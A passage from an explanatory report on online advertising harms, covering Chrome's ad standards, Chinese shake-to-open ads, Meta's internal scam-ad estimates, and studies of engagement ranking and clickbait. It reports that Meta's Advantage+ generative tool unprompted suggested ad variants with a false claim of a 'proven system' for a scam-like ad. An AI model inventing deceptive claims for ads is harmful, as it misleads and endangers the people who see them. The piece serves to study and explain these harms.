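The Coalition can't remove advertisements itself, but Google has enforced the standards through its Chrome browser since February 2018, first in North America and Europe, and worldwide since July 2019. Google reviews a sample of each site's pages, and at first a site failed if more than 7.5% of its page views included a forbidden format, as AdExchanger reported. MarTech's *FAQ* says the limit would later fall to 5% and then 2.5%.

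A failing site has 30 days to fix the problem. After that, Chrome blocks all the site's advertisements, not just the offending ones, although users can choose to see them. A site that earns 5% of its income from pop-ups therefore has a strong incentive to remove them, because it risks losing nearly everything it earns from Chrome users. To identify advertisements, Chrome checks the addresses from which the site's pages request images and code against EasyList, a public list that the ad blocker Adblock Plus also uses.

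Many sites did comply. Shortly before enforcement began, Google listed 1,408 sites with a "warning" or "failing" status, including established newspapers such as Canada's *Hamilton Spectator* (Nakashima, 2018, *Critics wary as Google's Chrome begins an ad crackdown*). Chromium Blog's *Building a Better World Wide Web* (2019) reports that by January 2019 two-thirds of the publishers that had ever broken the rules were back in good standing, and Chrome had filtered ads on fewer than 1% of the millions of sites reviewed.

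These figures show that enforcement changed what some websites did, but they don't measure how much it reduced visitors' annoyance. The low share of filtered sites could mean that the threat worked, or that few sites used the forbidden formats in the first place. The Coalition for Better Ads also quotes its director, Neal Thurman, as saying that the rate of ad-blocker installations on desktop Chrome in North America and Europe fell 60% between late 2016 and early 2020. There was no comparison group, so other changes could explain the fall. The figure also excludes blocking through network settings, which PPC Land reports has become common.

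The Coalition for Better Ads added four formats to its list of intrusive advertising formats in January 2026, including video advertisements that stay on screen as the reader scrolls. Google's help pages now define the two mobile formats, but PPC Land found it unclear whether Chrome filters sites that use them.

### The objection that Google wrote its own rules

Google belongs to the Coalition and sells more online advertising than almost anyone else. Fortune (2018), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that members said Google had come up with the Coalition and done most of its research. Other members said the forbidden formats generally didn't apply to Google's own business. Paul Boyle of the News Media Alliance, a newspaper association that helped write the standards, complained to Nakashima that Google was turning voluntary guidance into de facto law.

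The digital rights group EFF pointed out that the Coalition had no consumer or digital rights groups among its members. It also noted that the Coalition had not tested the advertisements that play before YouTube videos, and had exempted them from the rule against video that plays automatically with sound. In EFF's view, the standards also failed to address tracking and the mobile data that advertisements use, which are other reasons to install an ad blocker.

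However, Chrome blocks Google's own advertisements on sites that fail the standards. In 2020 the Coalition also added rules for short videos, which Chromium Blog describes as covering advertisements longer than 31 seconds that people can't skip within the first five seconds. This partly answers the objection about YouTube, but the rules still permit unskippable 30-second advertisements.

Thousands of people rated these formats as annoying, and few users would miss them. The conflict of interest doesn't make those rankings wrong. It matters more for which formats the Coalition tested and where it set the threshold for acceptable ads, because a company with Google's market share can gain from rules that are strict on its competitors' formats and lenient on its own.

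### Opening another app with a movement of the phone

The Coalition's surveys were about annoyance, but some formats also corrupt click data. In China, many apps show a full-screen advertisement for a few seconds while they start. By 2022, many of these advertisements opened another app, often a shopping app, if the phone moved. Users complained that just picking up the phone or taking a step could open a shopping app.

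Shake-to-open ads rely on two sensors that most smartphones contain. The accelerometer measures acceleration in three directions, and the gyroscope measures how fast the phone is turning, which software can use to calculate the angle. When the readings exceed limits set by the app or its advertising supplier, the software treats the movement as a response to the ad and opens the advertiser's app.

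Lower limits increase the number of recorded responses because more ordinary movements set off the trigger. Suppose an advertisement appears 100,000 times and 1,000 people deliberately respond, a CTR of 1%. If 4% of the other 99,000 people also set off a sensitive trigger by lifting or turning their phones, that adds 3,960 responses and raises the CTR to almost 5%. About four in five responses are then accidental. As with the fake download button, a click model trained on these records would give the advertisement an undeserved advantage in auctions.

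Some companies gain from this, at least for a while. The app that shows the advertisement earns more if it charges for each response. The shopping app can count the visitors as active users, and a few may buy something. But an advertiser that tracks purchases closely would notice that most of them leave immediately.

In 2022, China's Telecommunication Terminal Industry Forum Association published an industry standard that limits which movements can trigger a shake-to-open advertisement. It recommends that a shake count only if the acceleration is at least 15 metres per second squared, the phone turns by at least 35 degrees and the movement lasts at least three seconds, or under equivalent settings. Under the standard, walking, riding in a vehicle, or picking up or putting down a phone should not trigger the advertisement.

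The three limits work best together. Lifting a phone from a table to read it can easily turn it by more than 35 degrees, so the angle limit alone would exclude little. But the movement usually takes about a second, which is too short to meet the duration limit. The acceleration limit is less strict if the app doesn't subtract gravity, because an accelerometer at rest already registers about 9.8 metres per second squared, almost two-thirds of the required 15.

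### Chinese law on closing advertisements and deceptive clicks

The standard is voluntary, but some legal rules also apply. China's Advertising Law requires pop-up advertisements to have a clear close button that works with one click. The Measures for the Administration of Internet Advertising, in force since May 2023, extend this to advertisements that appear when an app starts. They forbid countdowns that must finish before an advertisement can be closed, fake close buttons, and close buttons that are hard to find. Another article prohibits using fake system messages, fake play buttons, false promises of rewards or other deceptive means to trick people into clicking.

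A working close button gives little protection against a sensitive trigger, since the phone may open the other app before the user can reach the button. Shaking also isn't among the deceptive methods listed in the Measures, so a regulator would have to treat it as one of the "other" means. In a February 2023 notice, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told app operators not to use highly sensitive shake triggers, or full-screen areas that respond to any touch, to induce people to open advertisements.

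The ministry enforces its rules mainly by testing apps, publishing lists of those that break the rules and setting a deadline for fixes. These lists have included apps whose advertisements jump to another app when the phone shakes. Apps that miss the deadline may be removed from app stores. For an app with a large audience, the threat of removal probably matters more than the fine for an advertisement without a proper close button, which is at most 30,000 yuan (about $4,000). If an advertiser paid $0.10 each time an advertisement opened its app, 40,000 accidental openings would cover that fine.

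If the app receives its sensitivity setting from a server, the operator can evade this kind of test by making the ad easier to trigger after the inspection or by using a different setting for some users. To rule this out, a regulator would need to test ordinary users' phones repeatedly or obtain records of every change to the setting.

### Accidental taps and fake close buttons elsewhere

Phone users elsewhere also open advertisements by mistake, usually by tapping them. Kaplan and Shtoff's method of counting very short clicks as accidental could also work for shaking, because the app that showed the advertisement can record how quickly the user returns. A platform could then choose not to charge for those responses and leave them out of its training data. In 2012 Google tried a simpler remedy for some advertisements in mobile apps, requiring anyone who tapped near the edge of the image to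 confirm that they meant to. This slightly lowered the CTR.

Some websites cause mistaken clicks on purpose. Sekhar (2018), in *Further protections from harmful ad experiences on the web*, gives the examples of a play button that starts an unwanted download and a close button that opens more pop-ups. Chrome's existing protections missed more than half of these tricks, and nearly all of those missed involved harmful or misleading advertisements. From December 2018, Chrome therefore removed all advertisements from sites that persistently used such tricks. This rule is separate from the Better Ads Standards, whose surveys would not reliably detect a deceptive close button because it looks harmless until someone presses it.

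The Coalition's standard for mobile apps comes closest to covering China's app-opening advertisements. IAB Colombia lists video advertisements that appear when an app opens among the four types that people liked least. The standard covers the interruption but not what happens if the phone moves, and Chrome's website filter can't enforce it inside other companies' apps.

### What format rules can and cannot catch

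Format rules are useful where a fault can be measured, for example by an ad's height, duration or flash rate, or by the force of shake that opens it. A reviewer can check these without knowing anything about the product, and software can do much of the checking across millions of pages. Deceptive buttons take slightly more judgement, because the reviewer must compare a button's label with what happens when it is pressed, but the result is still easy to observe.

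PPC Land notes that the Better Ads Standards cover an advertisement's technical characteristics, not its design or message. A small, silent, motionless banner that makes false claims for a worthless tinnitus remedy can therefore meet all of them. Rules on closing ads and on shake-to-open would not affect it either, because people who believe the claims click on purpose.

Advertisers can also optimise for clicks while staying just within fixed limits. On mobile sites, an advertisement that stays on screen breaks the standard if it covers more than 30% of the screen. If larger advertisements attract more clicks, a system that maximises clicks within the rules will tend to choose one that covers 29%. In February 2026 Google added six new triggers for a full-screen advertising format on websites. According to PPC Land, the format falls outside the Coalition's prohibitions because its frequency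 is limited and users can close it immediately.

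## Scam advertisements and ad delivery at Meta

Format rules also miss outright fraud. Meta's staff estimated in 2024 that the company's platforms showed scam advertisements billions of times a day. Staff also noted that someone who clicks on one is likely to see more.

### The internal estimates

On 6 November 2025 Reuters published the first of several articles that used internal Meta documents to examine scam advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. This category includes illegal casinos, sexual services and banned medical products as well as fraud.

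A separate estimate covers "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta's platforms displayed these about 15 billion times a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That works out to about $1.28 per thousand impressions, which is a believable price.

Meta's software estimates the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud, and the company bans the advertiser only if that chance is at least 95%. A simple calculation shows what this threshold implies. Banning is worthwhile if

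*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

where *p* is the chance of fraud, *H* is the harm from leaving a fraudster active and *B* is the harm from banning an honest business. At *p* = 0.95 the two sides are equal when *B* is 19 times *H*. If a ban were the only option, the threshold would make sense only if one wrongful ban were as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters active. That is hard to defend for schemes that take people's savings.

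Meta had a milder measure, which it called penalty bids, for suspected scammers below the threshold. They had to pay more than other advertisers to win an auction. Meta has not published the formula, but such a penalty could work as follows. Suppose an honest advertiser and a scammer each bid $1.00 per click, and their advertisements have predicted CTRs of 1% and 2%. A thousand impressions are worth $10 and $20 to the platform, so the scammer wins and pays $0.50 per click in a second-price auction. If the penalty divides the scammer's score by 1.5, the scammer still wins but pays $0.75. The scammer loses only if the penalty more than halves the score.

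A penalty of this kind removes the scam ads that are worst at attracting clicks and makes the others more expensive to run. Scammers who make a lot of money from each victim can raise their bids to compensate.

Meta was also lenient with repeat offenders. Small advertisers could promote financial fraud until Meta had flagged them at least eight times, and some large spenders kept their accounts despite more than 500 strikes.

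### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying that it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later found that the true share was lower, but he declined to give it. He also said that Meta made the estimate to validate its planned spending against fraud and other abuses, and then went ahead with that spending.

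Stone said that users, legitimate advertisers and Meta all wanted scams gone. He said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. The company had also substantially increased the number of staff working on the problem.

Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to. He said the penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests they reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. One manager had written that the team vetting advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

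Stone disputed the 10% figure but offered no correction to the narrower estimates of 15 billion showings and $7 billion, so those still stand. The fall in user reports is some evidence of improvement, but only if people kept reporting what they saw. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which could easily discourage people from reporting advertisements as well.

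### How one click brings more scams

When someone worried about their savings clicks on an advertisement in which a celebrity appears to recommend a trading scheme, the platform records the click as a sign of interest, as it would for an advertisement for boots.

That click then changes what the system predicts about the person. In a simple model like Yahoo's, which compares a list of numbers for the user (*u*) with one for the advertisement (*a*), training responds to a click by moving the user's list a little towards the advertisement's:

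*u*_new = *u* + η(1 − *p*)*a*

Here *p* is the model's earlier prediction of the chance of a click, and η sets the step size. The new list also raises the prediction for any other advertisement whose numbers resemble *a*, which probably includes other investment scams. If the total that the model converts into a probability rises by 0.7, a predicted CTR of 1% becomes about 2%. Meta's models are far more complex, but they also use past behaviour to predict future interest.

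In the next auction, the person's higher predicted chance of clicking lets a similar scam beat an honest advertiser that bids more per click. The person then sees more scams, and each new click raises the prediction further. People who ignore these advertisements see fewer of them, so the scams gradually concentrate on those most likely to respond.

Counting purchases instead of clicks would not necessarily break this loop, because a payment to a fraudster also looks like a successful conversion, at least until the victim complains. That can take a long time, because fake investment platforms often display invented profits and may let people withdraw a small amount, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

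The evidence that clicking on a scam ad leads Meta to show a person more of them is an observation in the company's own documents. Reuters gives no figure for the increase, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Harm from the design of a scam

The loop does harm by changing who sees an advertisement, even if its wording and pictures stay the same. A scam that draws 5 clicks from 1,000 people chosen at random might draw 50 from 1,000 people who have clicked on similar scams before. Design can do separate harm by making the scam more convincing to everyone who sees it.

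Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, came across the second problem in November 2025, when he bought Facebook and Instagram advertisements asking people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The advertisements reached over 20,000 people and brought more than three dozen inquiries. He told those who inquired that he was a reporter and that such returns were too good to be true.

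Before the advertisements ran, Meta's Advantage+ tools suggested ten variants with new pictures and text. One advertised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", although no such system existed. Meta proposed running all of them and moving Horwitz's money to those that performed best. He declined, partly because some of the claims were false.

This shows that Meta's software could make a scam's claims stronger and more specific without being asked. A model that only imitates advertising copy could also have written the false claim, so training on clicks may not have caused it. The variants never ran, so it is unknown whether they would have attracted more people.

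### Who sees problematic advertisements

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, by Muhammad Ali and colleagues, examined how Facebook delivered real advertisements. The researchers recruited 184 people in the United States and analysed data from the 132 who contributed at least 30 advertisements. For three months, a browser extension recorded the advertisements each person saw when using Facebook on a computer, along with Facebook's explanation of whom the advertiser had targeted. Data collection ran from November 2021 to September 2022.

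The researchers and two trained students labelled 32,587 of the 88,509 distinct advertisements. They judged whether an advertisement was deceptive by visiting the advertiser's website and Facebook page and reading customer reviews. They labelled 1.8% as deceptive and 3.9% as clickbait. Participants disliked about 49% of the advertisements in each group, compared with 29% of ordinary ones.

The study's "problematic" category also includes potentially prohibited products and sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. The category made up 12% of the advertisements the average participant saw. More than half of the problematic advertisements concerned sensitive subjects, including ordinary credit cards and mortgages, so the 12% is not a measure of fraud.

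Only 36 participants received 80% of the showings of deceptive advertisements, while 60 participants received 80% of the showings of ordinary ones. The feedback loop would produce this pattern, but the study didn't record clicks, so other explanations are possible.

To separate the platform's influence from the advertiser's, Ali and colleagues examined untargeted advertisements. About 21% of advertisements used Facebook's default setting, which made all 267 million adult users in the United States eligible to see them. If older people still received more clickbait among these advertisements, the advertiser's choice of audience could not be the reason. The researchers calculated each participant's share of problematic advertisements, both among all advertisements and among the untargeted ones, and used regression to estimate differences between groups of participants.

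| Group and type of advertisement | Difference among all advertisements | Difference among untargeted advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980: all problematic | +5.1 points | +7.7 points |
| Born before 1980: clickbait | +1.7 points | +4.1 points |
| Women: all problematic | −6.4 points | −5.9 points |
| Black participants: clickbait | +1.3 points | +1.1 points (could be chance) |
| Hispanic participants: deceptive | +0.5 points (could be chance) | +2.8 points |

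The paper's text gives the first clickbait figure for older people as 1.3 points instead of 1.7. Women saw fewer problematic advertisements mainly because they saw fewer advertisements for financial products, some of which may be useful.

The result for older people is good evidence that Facebook's delivery system contributed to the difference. Advertisers also contributed, by including older people in the audiences for clickbait and deceptive advertisements more often than for ordinary ones. The Hispanic result is much less certain because the panel had only 16 active Hispanic participants. The researchers conclude that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them, but the estimate hardly changes between the two columns, and the second has a wider margin of error.

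Even the result for older people doesn't prove that click prediction was responsible. Advertisers may pay more to reach younger adults, which would leave more space in older people's feeds for clickbait from low bidders. Ali and colleagues couldn't see advertisers' budgets or the predictions that decided each auction.

### Lawsuits and regulators

The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing Reuters' reporting. On 22 October 2026 Rhode Island became the first state to sue, following a similar case by Santa Clara County in California. Rhode Island alleges that Meta helped design scam advertisements and used its targeting and optimisation tools to find people likely to respond (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*).

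The press release also credits Reuters with finding that Meta knows which users are most vulnerable to scams and uses this knowledge to help advertisers reach them. That goes further than the November 2025 article, which describes a general system that predicts users' interests and, as a result, shows more scam ads to people who click on them. A court could treat deliberately helping advertisers find victims very differently from tolerating a known side effect of the system.

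Users have also sued Meta. In September, three people from Florida, Georgia and Illinois alleged that Meta actively helped to create, place and target fraudulent cryptocurrency advertisements (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). Levine (2026, *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit*) reported in October that no court had yet certified a class for such a case, which would let the plaintiffs represent other victims. A November lawsuit alleges a form of the feedback loop in which people who had lost money then saw advertisements from fraudsters offering to recover it (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*).

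The focus on Meta's tools has a legal purpose. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what other people publish, but not for content they help create. Machine-written claims like those Horwitz received could therefore weaken Meta's protection more than its choice of who sees an ad does. The Consumer Federation of America argued in July that the law doesn't give Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

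Later that month, Facebook users asked a federal appeals court to let another case continue, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta has also argued that its terms of service never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements were shown billions of times in the EU. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk, had failed to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk, and had given users inadequate tools for reporting them.

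Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can still contest them. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or more than $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of over $200 billion. In internal documents, Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, far less than a year's income from higher-risk scams, but a fine near the EU maximum would exceed that income.

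The Commission suggests remedies including verifying advertisers, training reviewers and sharing warnings with banks. These could reduce the number of scams that enter the auction, but none directly changes how the system chooses viewers for the scams that remain.

### Losses and removals

People reported to the FTC that they lost $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media. This is the closest official US figure for losses to scams that began with an online advertisement, but it also includes scams that began in other ways, such as through fake profiles and hacked accounts. No official figure isolates the losses that began with advertisements. More than 40% of the people who lost money to social media scams said it started when they ordered something they had seen in an advertisement. Investment scams, which often began with an advertisement or post, accounted for $1.1 billion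 of the losses.

Facebook accounted for $794 million of Americans' reported losses to social media scams, WhatsApp for $425 million and Instagram for $234 million, together about 69% of the $2.1 billion total (Munis, 2026, *Americans lost $2.1 billion to social media scams last year*). True losses are probably much higher, since a study cited by the FTC found that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau.

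Reported losses tripled from $261 million in 2020 to $789 million in 2021, then grew more slowly. Meta released its first model for writing advertising text in November 2023, too late to have caused the 2021 increase.

Meta told Munis in April 2026 that it had removed over 159 million scam advertisements in the previous year and that user reports per advertisement viewed had fallen by more than 55%. It had also barred US advertisements for financial services from linking to messaging apps and was expanding advertiser verification. In December Meta again cited 159 million removals, along with 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams. These totals don't show how many scams got through, or how many people saw the removed advertisements before Meta took them down.

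### Weak enforcement and revenue incentives

Meta's experience in China suggests that enforcement has a large effect on the number of scams. Chinese businesses can advertise to people abroad, and in 2024 they brought Meta over $18 billion in revenue. According to the documents Reuters reviewed, about 19% of this came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and readmitted new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

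Reuters does not report any change in click prediction that would explain such a fall and recovery. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

When software flagged an advertisement from one of Meta's main Chinese agencies, Meta's rules left it running until a person had reviewed it. This could take days, which gave scammers extra time. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had placed $28 million of prohibited advertisements in a month, mostly through agencies with this protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, another replied that "the revenue impact is too high".

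The disputed 0.15% limit would have allowed the vetting team to cost Meta about $135 million in revenue over six months, compared with $3.5 billion of revenue from higher-risk scams. This comparison understates how much the team could do, because when Meta removes a scam ad, another advertiser usually fills the space and Meta loses only the difference between the two prices. Even so, a limit on lost revenue gives the team a reason not to act against suspected scammers whose ads are profitable.

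Google also uses predicted clicks to rank advertisements, but a Meta review of online forums where fraudsters discuss their work concluded in April 2025 that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta estimated that verifying all of its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who remained unverified would cost up to 4.8% of revenue. It decided to wait until laws required verification. Stone told Reuters that verified advertisers now supply 70% of Meta's revenue and that verification works best alongside other tools.

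Taiwan made verification compulsory and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. In Meta's tests, verification in markets that required it cut scam advertisements by as much as 29%. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scams, but it had also introduced its own scanning software and a public reporting system.

Meta's delivery system undid part of the benefit. Weak checks had let scammers advertise, and many had selected several countries. When Meta blocked them in Taiwan, its software automatically showed their advertisements more often in the other countries, without any further effort by the scammers. Staff noted that the revenue and the harm moved there too.

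Meta could measure how much clicking on scam advertisements increases the number of scams users are shown. For a random group of users, it could delete from its prediction data every click on an advertisement that it later removed as fraudulent, then compare how many scam advertisements this group and other users saw.

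## What engagement-optimised content does to users: headlines, feeds and a nine-year advertising experiment

Scams do severe harm to a minority of users. The effect of optimising for clicks on everyone else is less clear, because few published experiments have varied the advertisements people see and measured how they fared. Much of the evidence comes from news headlines and social media feeds, which publishers and platforms also optimise for clicks and other engagement, and only some of it applies to advertising.

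### Negative words in headlines

Upworthy, a news website founded in 2012, grew rapidly by testing headlines on its readers. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for each story, and the site showed the most promising ones to random groups of visitors to see which drew the most clicks. Advertisers use essentially the same procedure in A/B tests.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues obtained 22,743 of these tests for *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). The tests included about 105,000 versions of headlines and drew 5.7 million clicks. The researchers dropped tests without at least two different headlines and analysed the remaining 12,448. They used a standard dictionary to count positive words, such as "love", and negative words, such as "wrong", and compared headlines for the same story.

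In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click-through rate (CTR) by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, and they are small. The average CTR was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, which is 32 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions. An editor comparing two headlines with 100,000 impressions each could not tell that difference from chance.

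Small effects can add up when software searches for them across many tests. If each word had the same effect, adding three negative words would raise click-through rate by about 7%, roughly the increase Meta got from training AdLlama on clicks.

Words associated with sadness raised CTR, but words associated with fear lowered it, as did moral language. Words associated with anger had no clear effect. Longer headlines got more clicks, and length had a larger effect than negativity. CTR fell over the site's lifetime, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new.

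The random assignment shows which headline drew more clicks, but not whether negative words were the reason, because editors wrote whole headlines and other features changed along with those words. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work had a CTR of 0.92%, compared with 0.21% for one that asked people who support the troops to give 12 minutes of their time. The first headline is more negative, but it also gives far more information about the story.

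Robertson and colleagues don't measure harm or make any claim about how readers felt, and someone who clicks on a sad headline may be glad to have read the article. The result probably applies best to content farms, which, like news sites, earn money from the visit itself. A company selling shoes has more reason to avoid gloomy wording, because it wants people to like the product as well as click.

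### Angry tweets and what users say they want

Social media feeds rank posts by more than clicks. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings of the chronological tweets typically varied.

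| Measure | Engagement-ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
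| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent therefore did not reliably show whether people wanted the political tweets they saw.

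Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-ranked one, and readers felt happier. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed.

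The researchers reduced this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Hostile content fell sharply, and users did not see more from their own side than in the other feeds. The simulation can't show what a platform could achieve with its full supply of tweets, because it had only about twenty to choose from, half of them picked for engagement.

The team did not collect advertisements, and most advertisements have no political opponents to attack. The anger in Twitter's feed may also come from rewarding replies and retweets rather than clicks. Robertson and colleagues note that sharing is public while reading is private, which might explain why anger had no clear effect on Upworthy's CTR. An advertising system trained only on clicks may therefore promote angry content less than Twitter's feed did. The gap between what people respond to and what they say they want is more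 likely to apply to advertising, since ByteDance found only a weak connection between CTR and the perceived quality of its video advertisements.

### Feeds over weeks and months

Reactions to single tweets may fade or build up over time. In a controlled experiment, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that personalised rankings that reward engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. Experiments on live platforms have found smaller or different effects.

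In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had discovered through it. Neither change significantly affected well-being or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

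*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed the feeds of the 9,386 participants, except those in a control group, for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added articles from credible news sources.

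Together the five reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the same changes might have larger effects if they also covered phones.

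These two experiments give little evidence that engagement ranking makes the average user noticeably unhappier, at least over a few months. They also suggest that a platform can show less divisive content without users spending much less time on it. Neither experiment measured advertising revenue, which would matter more to a platform deciding how to rank advertisements.

### A model of clickbait and quality

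Experiments of this kind change what individual users see, but most of the available content stays the same. Over time, creators also adapt to whatever the platform rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study this response with a mathematical model in which each creator chooses an amount of quality, *q*, and an amount of clickbait, *c*. In its simplest version:

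cost to the creator = *q* + γ*c*

engagement = *q* + *c*

benefit to the user = *q* − *c*/*t* + α

Here γ is the effort clickbait takes relative to quality, always less than 1, and *t* is the user's tolerance for clickbait. α is the benefit of content that took no effort, compared with doing something else. Users ignore anything whose benefit is below zero. The platform shows each user the most engaging of the remaining items, and the creator of that item earns 1.

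Suppose there are two creators, adding clickbait takes no effort, and *t* and α are both 1. A creator with a quality of 0.3 can add 1.3 of clickbait before the user's benefit falls below zero, for an engagement of 1.6. A creator with a quality of 0.6 can add 1.6, for an engagement of 2.2, and wins. Users tolerate more clickbait in better content, so quality and clickbait rise together.

Neither creator will choose a quality above 1, because it would cost more than the prize. Any predictable choice below 1 invites the rival to do slightly better, so in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. The higher of the two averages 0.67. The formulas give these results for different ways of choosing what to show:

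| How the platform chooses | Average quality shown | Average clickbait shown | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, with free clickbait | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, with clickbait at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance and α is above zero, ranking content by engagement is always worse for them than choosing it at random. Engagement ranking produces better content, but clickbait cancels the entire benefit. If α is zero or less, users get no benefit from either method. When tolerance varies, either method can be better for users.

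The link between clickbait and quality holds across all content if users tolerate clickbait equally and making it takes some effort or money. If users' tolerance varies, the link holds among items aimed at people with the same tolerance. If tolerance varies widely enough, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators target separate small groups and have little reason to improve quality for any of them.

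Immorlica and colleagues also prove that, when all users have the same tolerance for clickbait, making it harder to produce lowers the average quality people see, because creators spend more of their effort on it. They suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make gaming them easier. This might not benefit users, though, since those in the table's example are slightly better off when clickbait is harder to produce, despite the lower quality.

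The researchers tested this with survey data on tweets and found that angrier tweets tended to have more likes, though the correlation was weak (0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds). Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since they are themselves a form of engagement and anger may attract them directly.

For advertising, the model's prediction depends on α. An advertisement made with no effort is probably worth little or nothing to most people who see it, and in that case the model predicts no difference between engagement ranking and random choice. But the model assumes that people can recognise bad content and avoid it. Someone fooled by a fake download button can't do that, so the model leaves out the harm from successful deception.

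### Facebook without advertisements

The best direct evidence on ordinary advertising comes from an experiment that Facebook began in 2013. Facebook randomly assigned 0.5% of its users to a news feed without advertisements for as long as they kept their accounts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these people valued Facebook more than users who saw advertisements did.

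In March and April 2022 the team surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries. It offered each user a randomly chosen amount, one of nine between $5 and $100, to give up Facebook for a month. Some of those who accepted would later get the offer for real. Someone who valued a month of Facebook at $30 would do best to accept $40 and refuse $20, so users had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers emailed real offers to 381 people, and 113 of them stayed off Facebook for the month and received the money.

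A single answer says only whether a person's valuation is above or below one amount. To estimate the median, the researchers fitted a curve to the answers in each group:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* ln(offer))))

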